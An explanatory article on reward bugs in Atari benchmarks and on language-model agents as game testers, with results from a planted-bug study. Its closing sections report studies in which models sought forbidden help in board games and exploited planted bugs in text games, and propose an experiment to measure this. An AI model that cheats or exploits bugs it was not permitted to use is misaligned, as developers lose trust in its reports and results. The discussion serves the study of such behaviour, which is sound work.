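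Researchers working with old console games often correct the reward rather than the game's code. Asterix has the same fault as Montezuma's Revenge, a false penalty of a million points when the score rolls over. This made Toromanoff and colleagues' agent appear to collapse in Asterix while it was playing almost perfectly. They also found the fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommend ignoring any reward below −1,000, because none of their 61 games normally gives one. Unlike a rule written for one bug in one room, this threshold catches the same fault in games nobody has checked.

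### Agents as game testers

Agents that tend to find faults in a game can help developers fix them. Salge and colleagues evolved their Rise of Atlantis players to help find bugs in 2008. In 2024, Balyo and colleagues used records of past games to learn what each action does, then had a planning program write test scripts. SMART, a 2025 system, uses a language model to interpret changes in a game's code and direct reinforcement learners towards particular objectives.

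Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, describe Buddy, a tester they built at Riot Games using ordinary language models with no additional training. They tried it in Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game, so the models could not rely on walkthroughs in their training text.

Buddy gives commands such as "talk to this character" and receives a report of what happened. It mostly reads the game state directly but can request a screenshot. If the model stops before reaching its goal, the software prompts it to continue, which limits one kind of stalling.

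Buddy completed the main quest and a second questline in 12 of 14 runs when told only to "win the game". In these runs, the player could not be hurt and won every fight instantly. In a separate run with normal combat, GPT-6 Astra fled from bandits when it had 5 health points left, bought armour, recruited two allies and returned to win. It finished the main quest in 39 minutes.

#### Finding planted bugs

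To measure bug finding, Maniar and Banatt made two versions of each of 48 quests or groups of quests, one with a planted bug and one without. Thirty-seven of the planted bugs broke the game, for example by letting the player destroy an item needed later. The other 11 were design problems, such as misleading directions or a quest log that gave away a twist.

The agents had to complete each quest and report any problem they saw, describing what they had expected and what had happened. They could not read the game's code. A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged each report using the code, a list of the planted bugs and a full record of play. It credited only reports that the record supported, including reports of real bugs that nobody had planted.

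| Model | Planted bugs found, of 48 | Reports | False reports | Unplanned bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 (44%) | 36 | 3 (8%) | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 (54%) | 74 | 2 (3%) | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (65%) | 67 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 (65%) | 56 | 6 (11%) | 10 |

False reports were rare, so a developer would waste little time checking them. But even the best models missed 17 of the 48 planted bugs, so a quest without a report could still be broken. The agent may never have reached some of the bugs it missed.

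The results are less suitable for ranking the models because Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per quest, while Luna and Sol had 30 minutes and a higher reasoning setting. Sol also judged its own reports. Maniar and Banatt do not say how often a human tester would agree with the judge, or how many of the bugs a human would find.

Buddy's successful runs can also help developers test a game after a patch. A coding agent turned one full playthrough into a script that finishes in 7.6 minutes without a language model. Developers can run it on every new version to check that the game can still be completed. The script is written only to complete the original objective, so it is unlikely to reveal new exploits.

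### Would an agent that reports a bug avoid using it?

Maniar and Banatt measured what agents reported, not whether they exploited the bugs. None of their seven categories of planted bug was specifically for faults that help the player, such as unlimited money. Most of the bugs made a quest harder, more confusing or impossible, so even an agent trying only to finish had good reason to report them.

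Maniar and Banatt also wanted the agents to work around problems. One agent got stuck between a cart and a rock, freed itself after several attempts and carried on, which they describe as desirable. A tester may even need to trigger a bug several times to describe it properly. An agent that refused to touch bugs would be a worse tester, so good testing can require behaviour that restraint would rule out.

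Other studies suggest that models that report bugs well may still cheat or exploit bugs. GPT-6 Astra made no false reports in Dogwood, but it sought forbidden help in a quarter of its board games in *CheatBench*. Roth and colleagues found that models used planted bugs in about a third of their series of text games, although nobody had asked them to report bugs there. Explicit bans reduced such behaviour in several studies, and asking models to report bugs might also reduce it by showing that the developer considers them faults.

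To test directly whether agents exploit the bugs they report, researchers could plant a bug that benefits the player, such as a shop that pays more for a sword than it charges. They could give every agent the quest, ask half of them to report bugs as well, and record every report and sale. If agents reported the shop and kept selling it swords, developers would know that an agent that reports a bug may still exploit it.
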